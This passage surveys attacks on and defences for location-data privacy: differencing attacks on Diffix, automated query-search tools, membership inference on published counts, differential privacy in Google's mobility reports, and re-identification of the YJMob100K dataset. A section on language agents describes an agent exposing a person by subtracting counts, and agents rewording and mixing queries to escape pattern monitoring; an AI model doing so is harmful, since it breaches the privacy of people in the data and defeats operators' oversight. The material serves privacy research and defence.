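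Diffix withholds counts below about four, and varies the exact threshold so that nobody can exploit it. To larger counts, it adds two random numbers for every condition in the question, each with a standard deviation of 1. A question with three conditions, such as "lives in this area", "visited the clinic" and "does not live in this house", therefore gets six random numbers. Their sum has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4, so the reported count is within 2 of the true count about two thirds of the time.

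The developers' paper *Diffix-Birch* (2018) calls the two kinds of random number static and dynamic noise. Static noise depends only on the condition, so it is the same in every question that uses that condition. A searcher who repeats a question a hundred times gets the same answer each time and so can't average the noise away, which Krumm could do with noisy car tracks.

Dynamic noise also depends on which people match the whole question. If someone from the house visited the clinic, leaving out the house changes who matches, so Diffix draws new dynamic noise. The two answers might then be 43 and 38, or 39 and 42, and the noise hides the difference of one person.

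### How the noise gave people away

Diffix's weakness appears when nobody from the house visited the clinic, because both questions then match the same people. The dynamic noise for the conditions the questions share is identical, so it cancels when the searcher subtracts one answer from the other, leaving only the noise from the extra condition. The searcher can therefore tell from the size of the difference whether the group changed.

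Gadotti and colleagues worked this out for a searcher who knows k facts about a person, enough to single that person out, and wants to learn one more. The searcher compares two questions whose groups can differ only by that person. Leaving aside rounding, the difference between the answers follows one of two normal distributions, written here as N(mean, variance):

- N(0, 2) if the person is in neither group
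- N(1, 2k + 2) if the person is in one of them

With five known facts, the standard deviation is about 1.4 if the person is in neither group and about 3.5 if the person is in one. A difference of 6 would be extremely unlikely in the first case but unremarkable in the second. Most differences are less conclusive, so the searcher combines several pairs of questions.

This method, the differential attack, was right about 90% of the time on artificial data that suited it, but only 64% to 69% of the time on four other datasets. One reason is that Diffix withheld many of the small counts that the method needed.

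Gadotti and colleagues sent their findings to Diffix's developers before publishing them. In a blog post, the developers acknowledged the attack but called it impractical, because the datasets they had analysed rarely met its assumptions. The modest results on the four datasets gave some support to this reply.

The researchers then found a better method, which adds redundant conditions, such as asking for people who are 23 and also at least 15. Such a condition doesn't change who is in the group, but it makes Diffix draw new noise. The difference between the paired answers hardly changes from one redundant condition to the next if the target is in neither group, but it varies much more if the target is in one of them. Before guessing, the method also checks whether it is likely to work on the target.

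The attack inferred the secret correctly for 87% to 97% of all the people tested in each of the four datasets. One dataset held two million simulated phone records, based on real patterns of behaviour and the geography of the United Kingdom. The searcher knew six places and times at which a person had or had not used their phone, and asked whether the same person had used it at another given place and time. The attack was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The few known points that single out a trace in a released file can therefore also expose further points when the data holder releases only counts.

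The attack used a median of 304 queries per person. A shorter version, which used at most 32, could target only 55.4% of people but was right about 91.7% of those it targeted. A limit of a few hundred queries per customer would therefore not have protected everyone.

Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own copy of Diffix, built from its published description, and assumed that the searcher already knew the target was in the database. In 2018, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro separately tested whether a searcher could find that out by asking Diffix how many people passed through different areas at different times. They concentrated on the 100 people with the most recorded locations, and correctly detected 50 of the 62 who were in the protected data. It is hard to know how much to trust a detection without knowing how many absent people they wrongly judged present. Their method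 also needed each target's full movements and about 32,000 queries.

### What Aircloak changed

Diffix's developers paid outside experts to attack it in two bounty programmes and changed the system in response. Cohen and Nissim had applied the reconstruction method to Diffix by using its built-in functions to select nearly random groups. Aircloak then restricted those functions.

*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) describes several other repairs. One allowed a question to exclude a value only if that value was among the 200 most common and at least ten people shared it. Under that rule, Diffix would reject the question that leaves out one house. Another rule forbade all exclusions for details such as account numbers, where most values belong to only one person. The developers also changed how Diffix generated the noise that depends on the group.

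Each repair addressed a known attack. Searching for others by hand could take experts months.

### Programs that search for attacks

QuerySnout, a program built by Creţu and colleagues, searches for attacks automatically. It starts with random sets of 100 queries and tries them on copies of Diffix that protect practice data. A simple statistical model learns to guess the secret from the answers. QuerySnout then keeps the sets that give the best guesses, alters them slightly and repeats the process for up to 200 rounds.

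The researchers tested QuerySnout on two sets of American census data and one of car insurance customers, none of which contained location traces. The program was given five facts about each target and had to guess a sixth, which the researchers had assigned at random so that chance guessing would be right half the time. Its guesses were right 78% to 80% of the time against the original Diffix. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 92% for a searcher who already had every other piece of data in the database. With only ten questions, accuracy was still 69% on one of the census datasets.

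These figures are lower than the 87% to 97% in the earlier study. The searcher in that study knew between 6 and 40 facts about each person and could add redundant conditions, whereas QuerySnout had only five facts and could not.

The weakness is not unique to Diffix, since QuerySnout also reached about 85% against the protections of TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses to share census data.

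QueryCheetah, from 2024, is 18 times faster. It works on one set of questions at a time and keeps replacing the least useful question with a random new one. This speed let Stevanoski and colleagues search a larger part of Diffix's query language and test the repairs.

| Defences in Diffix | Census data (smaller set) | Census data (larger set) | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original defences | 81% | 82% | 85% |
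| Repairs added, same questions | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| Repairs added, new search for questions | 76% | 76% | 84% |

The repairs lowered the accuracy, but a new search recovered some of the loss, and on the insurance data the repairs made almost no difference. Some people were also easier to expose than others by tens of percentage points, which the averages don't show, so a test on a few typical people could miss those most at risk.

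The researchers found that nearly all of QueryCheetah's success came from pairs of questions like those in the clinic example, with one question including the target and the other leaving the target out. A later version, Diffix Elm, prevents this by forbidding questions that filter people by any condition. Stevanoski and colleagues say that this drastically reduces its usefulness for general analysis, since an analyst can no longer ask how many people from one area visited a clinic.

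### When an agent writes the questions

QuerySnout and QueryCheetah show that finding revealing questions no longer takes an expert's judgement. Someone still has to obtain the software, prepare similar data and define the secret, but a capable coding agent could probably do much of that. Neither system is a language agent, and neither was tested on location data, so their accuracies don't show how well an agent would do against a service like Placer's.

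Both programs also search on copies of the service. The real service receives only the final questions, at most a hundred, so its operator never sees the thousands of failed attempts that might have raised suspicion.

An agent could also expose someone unintentionally. Suppose a user asks which streets have the most patients at a clinic, and the service withholds the count for a short street. An agent trying to complete the table might request the count for the whole neighbourhood, then for the neighbourhood without that street, and subtract the second from the first. Analysts routinely fill gaps in tables this way, and the user and the agent may not recognise it as a breach of privacy.

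Gadotti and colleagues suggest adding ordinary security measures to any such system: identifying users, watching for suspicious patterns, charging for questions or delaying the answers, and restricting what people can ask. Placer already does several of these things. With three analyses running at a time and each taking one to five minutes, 32 questions would take between about ten minutes and an hour, while 32,000 would take one to five weeks and many credits. Delays discourage long attacks much more than short ones, particularly when an agent is waiting for the answers.

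Agents may make it harder to spot patterns across queries, because they can reword each question, give it a plausible business reason and mix it with harmless ones. Pi receives questions in ordinary language, and their wording may reveal a customer's purpose. But according to Placer's guide, Pi doesn't retain the wording of earlier questions, even when it answers a follow-up. Judging each question alone would miss differencing, as a minimum group size does. Placer saves the conversations in the account's history, however, so a reviewer could compare them later.

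A data holder can also accept no queries and publish only counts it has chosen. Nobody can then request a count for an area drawn to exclude one particular house, but people can still combine the published counts, so Google added differentially private noise to its mobility statistics.

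## Google's mobility statistics: differential privacy for counts

Someone who already knows a person's movements may be able to tell whether published counts include that person, even when a company publishes only counts it has chosen. Researchers call this membership inference. It does the most harm when everyone in the count shares a sensitive trait. If a clinic published hourly totals of where its Alzheimer's patients went, anyone who detected a neighbour in those totals would learn the neighbour's diagnosis.

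### Detecting one person in a total

Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, ran the first such test on location data. They used four weeks of journeys from the 10,000 most used of London's prepaid Oyster travel cards, and three weeks of GPS positions from 534 San Francisco taxis. For each hour, they counted how many members of a group were at each London station or in each square of a grid over San Francisco.

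In one test, the searcher knew a week's movements of 1,100 cardholders, including the target. The researchers formed 400 random groups from these people, half of which included the target. They trained a program to distinguish totals that included the target from totals that didn't, then tested it on new groups. The score is the probability that the program ranks a total with the target above one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

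The best method scored 0.99 for groups of 10 commuters and 0.83 for groups of 100. For groups of 1,000, the average score was close to that of guessing, although the searcher could still score above 0.6 for 60% of the targets.

Large groups gave much less protection when their members stayed the same from week to week. A searcher who had seen earlier totals for the same groups, and knew which of them included the target, scored 0.99 even with 9,500 commuters in each. Taxis were harder to detect because they go wherever their passengers want. Commuters were easier to detect on a Monday (0.97) than on a Saturday (0.80). Totals can also help someone predict where a person will be, as the same team had found in *What Does The Crowd Say About You?*

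Few searchers have the traces of 1,100 other people, and companies have used this to dismiss the risk. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does not need those traces. The attack generates artificial traces from the published totals, using a version of the model that Farzanehfar and colleagues built to estimate unicity. The searcher needs to know only some of the target's own visits.

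They tested it on a month of phone records from a Latin American city and a week of tweets from Milan, with each total covering 1,000 people. A searcher who knew all of the target's visits scored at least 0.99 on both. Withholding every count of five or less brought the score below 0.55 but also removed 99% of the nonzero counts.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

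Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so no result can be more than about 10.5% more likely with the record than without it. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the record is in the data can become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure, which is 52.5%. This limit rises to 73% when ε is 1 and 99.995% when ε is 10. Some methods also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, on the right-hand side.

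The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The width of this distribution, called its scale, is Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the count. The distribution of the noisy count peaks at the true count, so adding or removing a record shifts the peak by at most Δ. This changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

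One person can change a count of people by 1, so with ε at 0.1 the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 14. The clinic counts of 41 and 40 from the earlier example might come out as 52 and 29, or as 33 and 47. Their difference has a standard deviation of 20, so it reveals almost nothing about the one visitor from the house. Unlike minimum group sizes and query auditing, differential privacy guarantees this protection whatever else a searcher knows, even against the neighbour who knows about the other 40 visitors.

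### Repeated questions and shared budgets

If the system draws new noise for each answer, a customer can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 1.4. Under the basic composition rule, the epsilons of separate answers add up, so the 100 answers have a total ε of 10.

That total ε of 10 is a worst case. Someone using this average to tell 41 visitors from 40 would be right about 64% of the time, far below the 99.995% that an ε of 10 permits. A finer calculation lowers the total to about 6.3 if the data holder accepts a δ of one in a million. But the risk grows with the number of answers, and after 1,000 the same person would be right about 87% of the time.

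A data holder therefore sets a privacy budget, the total ε it will allow, and stops answering questions when the budget runs out. If each question uses a fixed amount of ε, the refusal reveals nothing about the data, as in simulatable auditing.

Caching makes a privacy budget last longer, because the system can store a noisy answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question, without using more of the budget. The system in *Cache Me If You Can* (2022) stores only noisy answers and uses more of the budget only when an analyst needs greater accuracy. *Turbo* (Kostopoulou, 2023) describes a cache that also uses old answers to estimate the answers to new questions. On Covid and bicycle-hire data, it conserved 1.7 to 15.9 times more of the budget than simpler designs. If an agent rewords a question and the cache fails to match it to the stored answer, the system wastes some of the budget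 on a new answer, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

The accounting fails if the privacy budget is set per chat session. Suppose a service allows each session a total ε of 1, enough for ten answers at 0.1 each. A user who opens ten sessions can get 100 answers, which brings the total ε back to 10.

A budget for each account has the same weakness as query auditing, because people can pool their answers. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) calculates the effect for services that let many accounts search the same documents. If each account has an ε of 1, pooling answers weakens the protection to an ε of about 3.16 for ten accounts and about 7.07 for fifty. These totals are smaller than the sum of the accounts' budgets because of the type of noise these services use. The provider's ordinary checks would not detect the pooling, because no account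 exceeds its own limit.

The safest remedy is one privacy budget for the whole dataset, but one analyst who runs many queries can then use it up for everyone. As a compromise, *DProvDB* (2023) tracks how much of the budget each analyst has used and adds correlated noise to different analysts' answers, so that they learn less by comparing them.

### Google's COVID-19 reports

Google avoided the problem of unpredictable questions by choosing every question itself. In April 2020 it began publishing reports to help health authorities track changes in movement during the pandemic. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google protected the people whose data it used, all of whom had turned on its Location History setting.

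For each day, Google counted visitors to places such as shops, parks and stations, counted people who spent more than an hour at work, and calculated the average time spent at home. It did this for countries, regions such as American states, and smaller areas such as counties. It published only the percentage change from a baseline, which was the median for the same day of the week over five weeks in January and early February 2020.

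Google let each person contribute to at most four counts of public places per day at each geographic level. If someone went to all seven kinds of place in two countries on the same day, Google kept four of the 14 national contributions, chosen at random. The limit rarely took effect, since 99% of American users contributed to three or fewer county counts a day on average.

| Statistic | Countries | Regions | Counties | Total ε per person per day |
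|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to public places (up to four counts) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Time at home | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| People at work | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 2.64 |

The noise hardly affects large counts. In a county where 10,000 users visited shops, the noise has a standard deviation of 6.4, less than 0.1% of the count. Time at home needs more noise because one person can add up to 24 hours to the sum. Google subtracted 12 from each user's hours before summing them, which reduced the sensitivity from 24 to 12, then added 12 back to the average. With 10,000 users, the noise moves the average by about a minute.

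Noise distorts small counts more than large ones. Google discarded any statistic based on fewer than 100 people after adding noise, and any area smaller than three square kilometres. It also withheld percentages that had at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points. A rural district might therefore have no figures on some days, but the published figures were accurate enough for research such as *Impacts of Social Distancing Policies on Mobility and COVID-19 Case Growth* (2020), which used the same protected data.

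### Protecting a trip, a day or a person

The guarantee for the COVID-19 reports covers one person's data for one day, and the same limit does not apply to what all the reports together could reveal about that person. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) dates the data from 15 February 2020 to 15 October 2022, a period of 974 days. If Google kept the same settings throughout, the total privacy loss (ε) for one person could reach about 2,570.

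The privacy guarantee for an earlier Google dataset covered even less, just one count at a time. The dataset contained weekly counts, over a year, of people who travelled from one area to another, based on 300 million Google Maps users. Google shared it with researchers for a study of cities published in 2019. Google added noise to each count for an ε of 0.66 and removed counts below 100. According to the study, the data could raise an attacker's certainty about whether someone was in the dataset by at most about 16 percentage points over a random guess. This follows from the formula, since an ε of 0.66 raises a 50% probability to at most 66%.

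Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye objected in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (2022) that the limit applied only if each person made one trip. The dataset had 46,333 routes for Atlanta, each with at least 100 people. If each person had made only one trip, the data would have had to include at least 4.6 million of the area's 5 million inhabitants.

Three researchers tested the risk by simulating Google's method on real phone records. Their simulated attacker knew everyone else's data and the target's trips, and had to decide whether the target's data was included. If the target had made three different trips in a week, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time. One of the researchers had made 32 different trips in a week, enough for an attacker to be 95.4% certain.

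Replying to the critique, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) agreed that the 16% figure did not hold for the whole dataset and that they should have been more specific. The guarantee covered only whether a person had made a particular trip in a particular week. They argued that the real risk was lower than the test suggested, because Google counted each person once per route and used grid cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. They also said it was unrealistic to assume an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and maintained that the dataset was "highly aggregated and anonymous for all practical purposes".

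The point about counting each route once doesn't weaken the 95.4% figure, because the critics had already reduced 39 trips to 32 for that reason. Larger cells might reduce that count further. The reply is more convincing on practical risk. The attack by Guan and colleagues doesn't need anyone else's data, but nearly all the counts in their test were five or less, so Google's minimum of 100 would have removed almost everything the attack relied on. Still, the published figure greatly overstated how much protection the mathematics guaranteed for people's presence. *The impact of inter-city mobility on urban welfare* (2021) describes a Google research dataset with the same noise and minimum.

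| | Weekly trip dataset | COVID-19 reports |
|---|---|---|
| What the stated guarantee covers | One route in one week | One person's day |
| ε for that unit | 0.66 | 2.64 |
| Upper limit for one person over a week | 46.2 | 18.5 |
| Upper limit for one person over a year | 2,402 | 964 |

The weekly limit for the trip dataset assumes a person makes up to 70 different trips. Most people make fewer, so their totals are lower. Neither dataset has a useful guarantee that covers all of a person's data over a year.

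Event-level protection covers a single visit or trip, while user-level or person-level protection covers everything a person contributes. Protection for one person's day lies between them. Guan and colleagues compared per-visit and per-day protection on their phone records and tweets. With an ε of 1 for each visit, their method still scored above 0.9. It scored 0.84 on the phone records even when the searcher knew only a tenth of the target's visits and the data holder had also removed every count of one or less. With an ε of 1 for each person's day, the score fell below 0.55.

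Low scores of this kind are weaker evidence than the guarantee, because a better attack may exist. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (Liu, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program used in earlier tests had missed a more effective rule for data with Laplace noise, so those tests had understated the risk.

Stronger protection can also ruin detailed statistics. In the London data, one cardholder could contribute to the hourly station counts up to 207 times in a week. When Pyrgelis and colleagues protected a person's whole week with an ε of 1, the average error was about 80 times the size of the counts. Protecting only single visits reduced the error to 30%, but removed little of the searcher's advantage. A method designed for data that change over time protected privacy better, with an error of about 70%. Google could protect a whole day because it published daily figures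 for large areas, where a person appears in few counts and each count is large.

The COVID-19 reports also give only categories of places, such as parks, rather than exact locations. Guan and colleagues point out that their attack requires the locations of the counted places, and that nobody has measured the risk without that information.

### Budgets for language agents

One request to a language agent can lead to dozens of database queries that the user never sees. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that sensitive information can leak through the agent's queries, intermediate results and memory as well as its final answer. They list accounting for a privacy budget across a session of many steps as an open problem.

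Agents often repeat failed steps, which makes it easy to miscount private calls. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the maximum number of private calls in advance and counting every call against the privacy budget, including failures and retries. In its example, an agent drafts four prompts with up to eight calls each. At an ε of 0.025 per call, the total ε for drafting is at most 0.8, however many calls fail. *ReBound* (2026) addresses the case where an analyst's next question depends on the last answer. It reuses earlier results where it can, and if the remaining budget is too small for the requested accuracy, it proposes the smallest reduction in accuracy that would fit.

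Other systems rely on a model's judgement instead of a privacy budget. In *Query, Don't Train* (2025), an agent queries patient records but can receive only statistics covering at least two patients, and a second model checks each query against a list of rules. A minimum of two is weak protection, because anyone who knows one patient's value can work out the other's from their average. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) trains database question-answering models to resist attacks that combine several harmless-looking queries. This could stop some attacks that a minimum group size would miss, but it sets no mathematical limit on how much the answers reveal together.

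Google's confusion between a trip and a person also has a close parallel in agents that search private documents. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five such systems that use differential privacy. For three, the stated ε applies to a single answer and ranges from 1 to 40. Under the general rule for combining answers, an ε of 10 per answer allows a total of up to 1,000 after 100 answers. All five systems also protect individual documents rather than people, so a document-level ε of 10 guarantees a patient with 20 records an ε no better than 200. If the agent shows the user an identifiable record as its source, the guarantee no longer applies to that record.

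One of the five keeps its total privacy loss from growing by using its whole privacy budget once, to make an artificial copy of the documents. The agent then searches only the copy, so further questions add no privacy loss. An agent can also query Google's published counts any number of times without learning more about anyone than the published files already reveal, but it can't get a count that Google chose not to publish.

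### Questions about one device

A system cannot give a useful answer to "Where does this device spend the night?" while keeping differential privacy at the level of a person. Differential privacy requires every answer to be almost as likely without the device's data as with it. Suppose there are 1,000 neighbourhoods and the searcher has no reason to favour any of them. With an ε of 1 for the device's whole trace, the system would name the right neighbourhood less than 1% of the time. Raising ε enough to make the answer reliable would remove the protection.

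Differential privacy also does not hide facts about a crowd, since the purpose of publishing counts is to reveal them. If 500 soldiers run around a remote base every morning, removing any one of them barely changes the total, so noise large enough to protect each soldier would still leave the base visible on Strava's heatmap.

Differential privacy does not protect data to which the holder has not applied it, such as the traces the Swiss agent started with or the public registers the agent searched.

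Some research also needs individual traces, because daily counts can't show the sequence of one person's trips. A data holder releasing such traces has to change the points themselves.

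## YJMob100K: noise added to individual points

YJMob100K is a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people over 75 days in a Japanese metropolitan area, collected through the smartphone apps of LY Corporation, formerly Yahoo Japan. In *YJMob100K*, Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2024) say they published it because researchers who predict people's movements had been testing their methods on different private datasets, which made the results hard to compare.

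YJMob100K rounds each position to a 500-by-500-metre square in a 200-by-200 grid, and each time to a half-hour slot on a day numbered from 0 to 74. It omits the name of the area and the dates. A reader can see that a person spent most nights in one square and most working days in another, but not where on Earth those squares are.

The users had signed a separate consent form for location data. New York University's review office decided that the project did not count as research on human subjects because the release left out the real dates and coordinates.

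### How the city came out

Pintér (2024) was the first to name the city, in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*. On a map of activity in the grid, the large empty patches looked like water. After rotating and flipping the map, Pintér recognised the two bays south of Nagoya. A program then slid the outline over a map of the region's coast until it found the best fit. Pintér had to stretch the map by 10% in one direction and squeeze it by 10% in the other, and estimates that the result is accurate to 500 metres at best.

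The method still identified the city when Pintér merged the data into larger squares, four kilometres wide. It also correctly located data from Toronto, London, Helsinki and Dallas–Fort Worth.

Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, also identified the city as Nagoya, but without relying on anyone to recognise a coastline. They divided the grid into 25 blocks, each 20 kilometres wide, and compared the activity in them with public population data for Japan's ten largest cities. They tried eight orientations because the dataset's publishers might have rotated or mirrored the map. Nagoya was by far the best match, with a correlation close to 1.

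They also say they aligned the grid with the real map to within metres, but the search they describe is too coarse for that. It moved the centre of the grid in steps of 0.01 degrees, which at Nagoya is about 1.1 kilometres north to south and 900 metres east to west, and stopped when no step improved the match. They give the centre to six decimal places, which would be a precision of about ten centimetres. In one of their checks, the coordinates they print for an exhibition hall are about 39 kilometres from the centre of the grid, but the hall's grid square is only about 16 kilometres from it, possibly because of a misprint.

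Pintér's 500 metres is the more believable figure. Even a perfectly placed grid would locate a phone only to a 500-metre square, which in a city can contain hundreds of homes.

### How the dates came out

To find the dates, Mishra and colleagues sorted the 75 days by the pattern of activity in the ten busiest residential squares. Some days had sharp morning and evening peaks, as working days do. Five of these usually followed two days without such peaks, so day 0 had to be a Sunday.

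Four Mondays and a Tuesday looked like days off. The researchers searched the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 for a stretch with holidays in the same positions and found one, starting on 15 September 2019. The Tuesday was the holiday for the emperor's enthronement ceremony. Their list also wrongly marks an ordinary Wednesday in November as non-working.

Activity collapsed on day 27, which by this calendar is 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. Yabe and colleagues declined to name the event but said it was a natural disaster, so the match confirms the calendar.

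### What the recovered file exposes

Once the place and dates are known, someone who saw a colleague near Nagoya station on a certain Thursday evening can convert the sighting into a square, a day and a time slot, and search the data for matching traces. Mishra and colleagues measured how often such knowledge would match only one trace.

| What the searcher knows | Share of people singled out |
|---|---|
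| One place and time | about 13% |
| Two places and times | about 97% |
| Home and work squares | about 68% |
| Home, work and one other regular place | about 91% |
| Home, work and two other regular places | about 98% |

In the 2013 phone records, two points were enough to single out only about half the people. YJMob100K covers a fifteenth as many people, so each person has fewer others to be confused with. It also records times at a finer resolution, and its publishers kept only users with many records.

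These shares apply only to people in the file. Yabe and colleagues put the sample at about 5% of the area's residents, and Pintér's comparison with the census suggests about 1%. Suppose 20 people in the real city have the same home and work squares and exactly one of them is in the file. A searcher who knows only that a colleague is one of the 20 has a 1 in 20 chance of having found the right trace. If the searcher also remembers seeing the colleague at a few places and times that match the trace, the chance is much higher.

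The study also reports that more than half of the people who visit "sensitive" squares can be singled out by the three such squares they visit most. A square counts as sensitive if it contains, for example, a pharmacy, a temple or a clinic, so a person in one may simply live there.

For ethical reasons, Mishra and colleagues did not try to link any trace to a named person. They reported their findings to the dataset's publishers and to Japan's data protection authority.

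### Privacy that depends on distance

Pintér concludes that publishers should add noise to the traces instead of hiding the area. The standard way to do this comes from *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2013). Its example is a person in a Paris café who wants a list of nearby restaurants without revealing their exact location to the company that supplies it.

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for this, because the phone's message would have to be almost as likely from London as from Paris. Geo-indistinguishability asks only that nearby places produce similar messages. If x and x′ are two possible locations, d(x, x′) is the distance between them and S is any set of possible reports, then:

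Pr[report in S, if the person is at x] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[report in S, if the person is at x′]

Here ε is measured per metre, so it can't be compared directly with the ε in Google's reports. Andrés and colleagues use ln 4 per 200 metres as their running example. With that value, a report can be at most twice as likely from one café as from another 100 metres away, and at most four times as likely if they are 200 metres apart. In the 200-metre case, someone who first thought the two cafés equally likely can become at most 80% sure which one the report came from. For places a kilometre apart the factor is 1,024, which by design is hardly any protection.

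The planar Laplace mechanism meets this definition. The phone picks a random direction, then a random distance r from a distribution with the density

ε² × r × e^(−εr)

and reports the point it lands on. The average distance is 2/ε, or about 290 metres in the example, and 95% of reports fall within 690 metres. To find restaurants within 300 metres of the café, the phone asks for everything within about a kilometre of the false point and discards what is too far away. In Paris the extra download came to about 318 kilobytes. The app does all this on the phone, so the company that answers the search never receives the true location. The user still has to trust the app, which does know it.

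Even for a single report, the mechanism's trade-off between privacy and service is worse than it sounds. In *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017) restated the guarantee as the error a searcher would make in estimating the true location. They found that other kinds of noise give the searcher a larger average error for the same loss of service. The mechanism also occasionally produces a point so far from the true location that the service's answer is useless.

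### A hundred reports from one home

A phone reports its location from home many times, so if each report gets new noise, the errors largely cancel out, as they did in Krumm's car tracks.

With ε at ln 4 per 200 metres, a single report has a root-mean-square error (a typical error size that gives more weight to large misses) of √6/ε, or about 353 metres. Averaging n independent reports divides this error by √n, so 100 reports reduce it to about 35 metres, around the width of a few houses. Choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all 100 reports instead reduces it to about 29 metres.

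The formal guarantee weakens even faster because the epsilons add up. A hundred reports from the same place have a combined ε of ln 4 per two metres. Andrés and colleagues say that independent noise suits only a small number of reports. The average person in YJMob100K has about 1,115 records, so a hundred from home would not be unusual, and a searcher can pick them out by looking at the night hours.

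### Keeping the same false point

The obvious remedy is to draw the noise once. The phone chooses a false home point, stores it and sends it every time its owner is at home. A thousand identical reports then reveal no more about the address than one does. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes a system for collecting statistics from users' devices that also stores a noisy answer and reuses it. The paper states that this fully works only if the true value stays the same or if its new values are unrelated to earlier ones.

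A person's successive locations are closely related. Someone who walks from home to the corner shop passes through several nearby places, and if each gets its own false point, the searcher can combine them. GPS readings also drift, so the phone has to treat two positions 20 metres apart as the same home and reuse the false point it already drew. The phone can't pick a new false home every month either, because each one would give searchers more information, as happened when Strava let users request new random zones.

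Even if the phone does all of this correctly, the false point still reveals some information. It is usually within a few hundred metres of the real one, so it reveals the neighbourhood. It also shows when the person comes home, leaves and spends a night elsewhere. Hardly anyone else will have exactly the same false point, so it permanently links the person's reports, even if the publisher changes the code number on the file.

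Two other designs try to limit the damage:

- *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (2013) lets the phone guess its next report from earlier ones and draw new noise only if the guess is too far off. This saves privacy budget when someone stays in one area.
- *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015) argues that such prediction isn't enough for home and work, and proposes a fence around each. All points inside the fence count as the same place, so no number of reports can separate them. The searcher may still learn where the fence is.

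### Three defences tried on the Japanese traces

Mishra and colleagues altered the recovered traces in three ways and checked whether they could still find the city and people's homes.

| Method | Finding the city | Finding regular places | Usefulness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo-indistinguishability, 1 km radius | Nagoya still the clear match | Errors in home locations grow, but only to a limited extent | Not measured separately |
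| Randomised response, ε of 2 or less per point | Not reported | Much harder | Population map badly distorted |
| Randomised response, ε of 6 or more per point | Not reported | Almost as easy as before | Population map mostly preserved |
| Shuffled squares | Nagoya still the best match, but weakly | Large errors | Almost none |

For geo-indistinguishability, the study drew new noise for every point. Nagoya could still be identified, as expected, because the comparison used blocks 20 kilometres wide and noise on the scale of a kilometre moves few people from one block to another. The method was never meant to hide a city. Its failure to hide homes is more serious, and the study probably understates it. The study took the square that appears most often at night as a person's home, and averaging the points might come closer to the true location. The study did not test keeping one false point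 per place as a remedy, and it gives no unicity figures for the noisy traces.

Randomised response takes no account of distance. The phone reports its true square with a certain probability and otherwise picks any other square at random, however far away. With k squares, the probability of the truth is

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

With all 40,000 squares in use and an ε of 6, a report is true only about 1% of the time, but repeated reports can still reveal a person's home. If a person has 300 night-time records, all from home, about three will show the right square. The other 297 will scatter over the whole grid and seldom land on the same square three times, so the home is often the most common square. With an ε of 2, the expected number of true reports out of 300 is only about 0.06, so the reports no longer reveal the home.

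The statistics become less accurate because the analyst has to estimate the population map from the same few true reports. Mishra and colleagues corrected for the known share of random answers, but at an ε of 2 the estimated map was still far from the real one. Even an ε of 2 per point protects a whole person only weakly, because over 1,115 records it adds up to 2,230.

The last method shuffled the numbers of the squares separately for each person, so neighbouring squares in the file were no longer neighbours on the map. It was never a realistic proposal, because it ruined the data for almost any purpose. Nagoya still had the highest correlation, about 0.4, which the researchers take as evidence that some of the city's pattern survives. This evidence is weak because, with only 25 blocks to compare, an unrelated pattern would match at least one of ten cities that well about one time in five.

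### Synthetic traces

Mishra and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't protect large sets of traces without ruining them. Their tests support this for noise added point by point, but they did not test synthetic traces, which belong to invented people, or differential privacy applied to a whole trace at once.

A synthetic trace comes from a program trained on real traces, which is meant to learn how people in a city move without copying anyone. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, tested four such programs with membership inference. A searcher with full access to each trained program tried to distinguish the traces used to train it from traces that were not. The searcher scored 0.70 against one program, MoveSim, and between 0.49 and 0.51 against the other three, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

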